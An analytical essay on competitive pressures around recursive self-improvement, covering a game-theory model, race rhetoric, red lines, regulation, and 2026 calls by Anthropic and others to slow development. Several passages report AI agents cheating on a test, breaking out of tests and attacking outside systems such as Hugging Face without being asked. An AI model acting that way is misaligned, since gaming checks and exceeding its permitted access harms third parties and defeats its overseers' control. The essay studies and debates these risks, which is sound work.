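If the first company to automate AI research would gain a lasting lead, each company would have a reason to get there first, even if it thought the project dangerous. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models this with two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each attempt does some expected damage, which both players suffer equally.

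The result depends on how large the damage is and whether a second attempt adds to it. It might not if, for example, self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, because one attempt would then be as dangerous as two. The table shows what two self-interested players would do.

| Expected damage | If a second attempt doubles the damage | If a second attempt adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
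| 0.25 | Both start, and each gains 0.5 | Both start, and each gains 0.75 |
| 0.75 | Both start, and each loses 0.5 | Both start, and each gains 0.25 |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Both start and each loses 0.5, or neither starts |

When each player who starts adds 0.75 in damage, the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. When the damage is 1.5 whether one or both start, each wants to hold back only if the other does. Once one has started, the other suffers the same damage either way and gains by starting too. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one will light candles anyway, the other loses nothing by lighting some too. He suspects that people reach this strange position gradually, because they got used to lighting small candles before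 anyone sold big ones.

His model leaves out the loss from falling behind. Suppose that a player who holds back while the other starts loses a further 1. Without that loss, neither player had a reason to start when the damage was 1.5 and added up. With it, if one player starts, the other loses 2 by joining in and 2.5 by staying out, so it does better to join. Both can still hold back, but only if each trusts the other. Persuading both players that the winner will keep its lead therefore makes the situation more dangerous, even though the technology hasn't changed.

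Whether real companies are in this position depends on what they believe about the damage and the lead. Anthropic uses the same logic when it writes that whoever continued during a pause "could inherit the lead". ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes a Substack post in which Joe Benton, who had just left one of Anthropic's safety teams, says many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

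In March 2023 Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, and later that month signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Newer companies have made self-improving AI their purpose. Conitzer lists Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, and Recursive says it is building "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Good presented the idea partly as a danger, and companies now use it to pitch to investors. Their wording shows where the idea came from, but AI agents had also become good enough at programming to make the business plausible, and founders might have tried the same thing under another name.

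### Race rhetoric and its readers in government

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, warned that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Leaders who think they are behind may neglect safety and refuse to cooperate, which can start a real race. That would add a risk of conflict, and the winner might gain too much power. They urged researchers to describe AI as a technology that countries could develop together for shared benefit. They explained how race rhetoric could do harm but did not measure whether it had.

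Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the American government would end up running the project to build it. Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka recommended it to her followers that September. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach human-level AI first.

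The commission's proposal resembled the essay and came five months after it, but that doesn't show that the essay influenced it. The commission's job is to study competition with China, so it could easily have thought of competing with China without the essay. Aschenbrenner himself turned his forecast into a business by starting an investment fund that bet on AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence of a Chinese national race to superintelligence. He said the story of such a race came largely from the United States, where people used it to argue against regulation and cooperation. If he was right, this race resembles the one to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had stopped trying to build one. But a race can become real after people have talked about it for long enough, so evidence that there was no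 race in 2025 does not show that there is none now.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue. His remarks are good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it changed any policy. *AI 2027* describes both a loss of control and a Chinese rival close behind, so readers can find in it both a warning and a reason to ignore that warning.

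Rivalry has not prevented all cooperation. Amodei praises the White House for agreeing with China in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Red lines, codes and an accord

Some precautions refer directly to AI that improves AI. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and published a list of red lines. The first was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Improvement included creating a new system of similar or greater ability. The explosion argument clearly influenced this rule, which would make little sense without it. But the scientists had no power to enforce the rule, and its wording is open to dispute. A company could say that it had complied if an engineer approved a month of automated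 experiments with one click.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for serious risks. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Bengio helped lead the drafting of its safety rules, so at least one person carried the concern from the Beijing statement into European policy, though many other people worked on the code and might have included the item without him.

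California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law does not single out research automation, but its coverage of internal use matters because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company, perhaps with a model the public had never seen. Most earlier rules applied only when a company released a product.

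The US federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the government was considering whether to give it legal force.

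Basu presents the accord as a response to a series of safety failures in which AI models broke out of tests and attacked outside computer systems. On this account, public arguments about an intelligence explosion were at most a background cause, since officials can respond to a hacking incident without accepting any of Good's claims.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, and promised not to "stifle" the technology. Writers on existential risk had spent decades trying to get governments to take superintelligence seriously, but the word has now entered official language as a boast. People who publicise a danger can't assume that those who pick up their vocabulary will also be cautious.

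### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause advanced AI development that all sides could verify. It did so in the same document in which it described Claude's share of its coding. It said it expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. An agreement would need leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

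The main difficulty is verification, which Anthropic compares to arms control. It points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the equipment has many other uses. The inspection systems behind nuclear treaties took decades to build, and the company thinks there is much less time for AI. Its promise therefore depends on a verification system that does not exist, and the company has not had to give up anything to keep it so far.

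In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports. On September 12 Amodei went further than his company had in June. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

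1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
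3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In January Amodei had written that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was fundamentally untenable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a test, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet.

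These are stated motives, but they suggest how the idea and the evidence worked together. The attack would have alarmed anyone, but the faster progress was alarming mainly to people who already knew the argument that AI could improve AI. A company might otherwise have seen it as very good news. Amodei also says he opposed earlier calls for a pause because he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, publicity can come too early to be useful, and the people who asked for a pause in 2023 would have used up their chance on the wrong models. But laws and inspection systems take years to develop, and work begun in 2023 might have been ready by now.

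According to ABC News, Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would adopt one of Amodei's proposals, giving access to outside evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman's response is some of the clearest evidence that a public appeal caused a company to promise a precaution, because he answered a specific proposal within hours. But it is easier for a company to promise a precaution than to slow down. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate incidents, Nolan reports, yet OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

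On November 30, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to work on its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives these figures, partly from Reuters.

Such a wait sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's proof rules out growth to infinity. But a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year if everything else were instantaneous, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. The company can also keep using its older models for research during the wait.

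In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought a 14-day wait was. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought that slowing to 85 would be a fairer comparison. In his optimistic case, six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway improvement and the capabilities he fears, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks, or to between 12 and 18 months under the proposed law.

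Anthropic also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic's June argument about unilateral pauses suggests why a company in a race would find such a pledge hard to keep. Warnings of an explosion inspire unconditional promises, but they also tend to strengthen the fear of falling behind, which undermines those promises.

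### Are the warnings marketing?

Anthropic warned more often and more loudly in the months before its shares began trading in November 2026. In June, it filed confidentially for the share sale and called for a verifiable pause. Basu reports that in a prospectus leaked in September, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Critics suspect that such warnings were meant to convince investors that the product is powerful. Quartz described Amodei's January warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". Salvaggio also discusses the claims about self-improvement alongside the planned sale, but does not say that Anthropic made them up.

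The timing is weak evidence, because the incidents and the measured acceleration happened in the same months. The prospectus is also a poor example of advertising, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, and shareholders can sue a company that hides one it knows about. Amodei's work on AI risk goes back to at least 2016, before Anthropic had a product to sell.

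A company's warnings about its own product can be honest and still help its business. Conitzer doubts that any company would build its marketing on the damage its product can do, and he thinks many of the worried employees are sincere. His doubt is reasonable for most products, but Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that these practices sometimes attract customers too.

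It is easier to believe that staff who resign are sincere, since they give up a job and often valuable shares. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on September 7 that he was leaving. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but thought they had to win because no rival would be as careful.

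Two employees who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. These statements make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the fear for the public. But they come from a few people who work on safety, and aren't evidence of how the sales department uses that fear.

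In September, while Altman was presenting new products, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The warnings concerned security rather than an intelligence explosion, but the report suggests that OpenAI worried too little in private. That is closer to the tobacco and oil companies' behaviour than anything critics have shown about exaggerated fears. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

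The market's reaction does not settle the matter either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced the 14-day wait. But they had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so they must have recovered by more than 10 percent before the announcement. One morning's trading can't show that the warning was profitable, because investors may have liked the delay or something unrelated, and they might have reacted differently on another day.

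In response to the charge, Amodei writes that Anthropic kept informing the public about risks even when this got it accused of hype, and that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have also argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. Nolan adds that when such models do depart from those intentions, the consequences can be worse.

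More importantly, Amodei concedes that his strategy of leading by example works best for the company in front, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the strategy's benefits don't justify that acceleration. Anthropic's progress encourages others to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. He adds that by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place. Amodei believes that Anthropic's existence has reduced the overall risk, but neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz can check this without knowing what OpenAI and Google would have done otherwise.

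In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* said that later events would show whether the company's call for a pause was principled transparency or strategic positioning. By December, Anthropic had made some small sacrifices, which are some evidence of principle, but a six-week delay is still compatible with either explanation.

### What silence would leave to insiders

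Even if public discussion can speed up a race, silence would not keep the argument from the companies, which already know it. OpenAI's leaders discussed a fast takeoff in 2016 and drew conclusions about how much to tell the world. The public learned of that exchange eight years later, because of a lawsuit, so outsiders could not object to the reasoning while it was shaping the company's policy.

The people making such decisions have a stake in them. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranks AI companies as a source of risk just after authoritarian governments. The companies control the data centres, know the most about using the models, and could influence many millions of users. Governments can also be slow to catch up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to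 say hello. If institutions are that slow, hiding the subject from them until the evidence is complete would probably leave them no time to act.

Public interest in self-improvement has already brought out information that companies might otherwise have kept private. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. The company urged competitors to publish similar figures, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). The article also included outside scrutiny from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who pointed out that people had been using AI models to help build their successors for years, and that experiments in which AI trained AI had brought only minor improvements.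 Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said full automation was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

They could disagree usefully because they had a specific figure to discuss. Companies are still hard to compare, since some count any contribution by AI to better models as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully automatic process. A regulator who had never heard of the idea would not know to ask for a common definition. Even now, Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence behind METR's assessment.

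Disclosure also has a downside. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build powerful AI and found that the danger could increase as teams learned more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind may see more reason to cut back on safety to catch up than one that doesn't know. This is a reason to give some figures to regulators or inspectors in confidence, but not to leave them with the companies alone.

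Silence would also delay work that nobody has done yet. In October 2026 Conitzer attended a meeting on AI safety where his group had to list conditions for acceptably starting full recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring the AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. He concluded that the participants, all specialists who had chosen to work on the question, were imagining entirely different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI, and others expected something people could no longer understand. Companies were already raising money to attempt recursive self-improvement.
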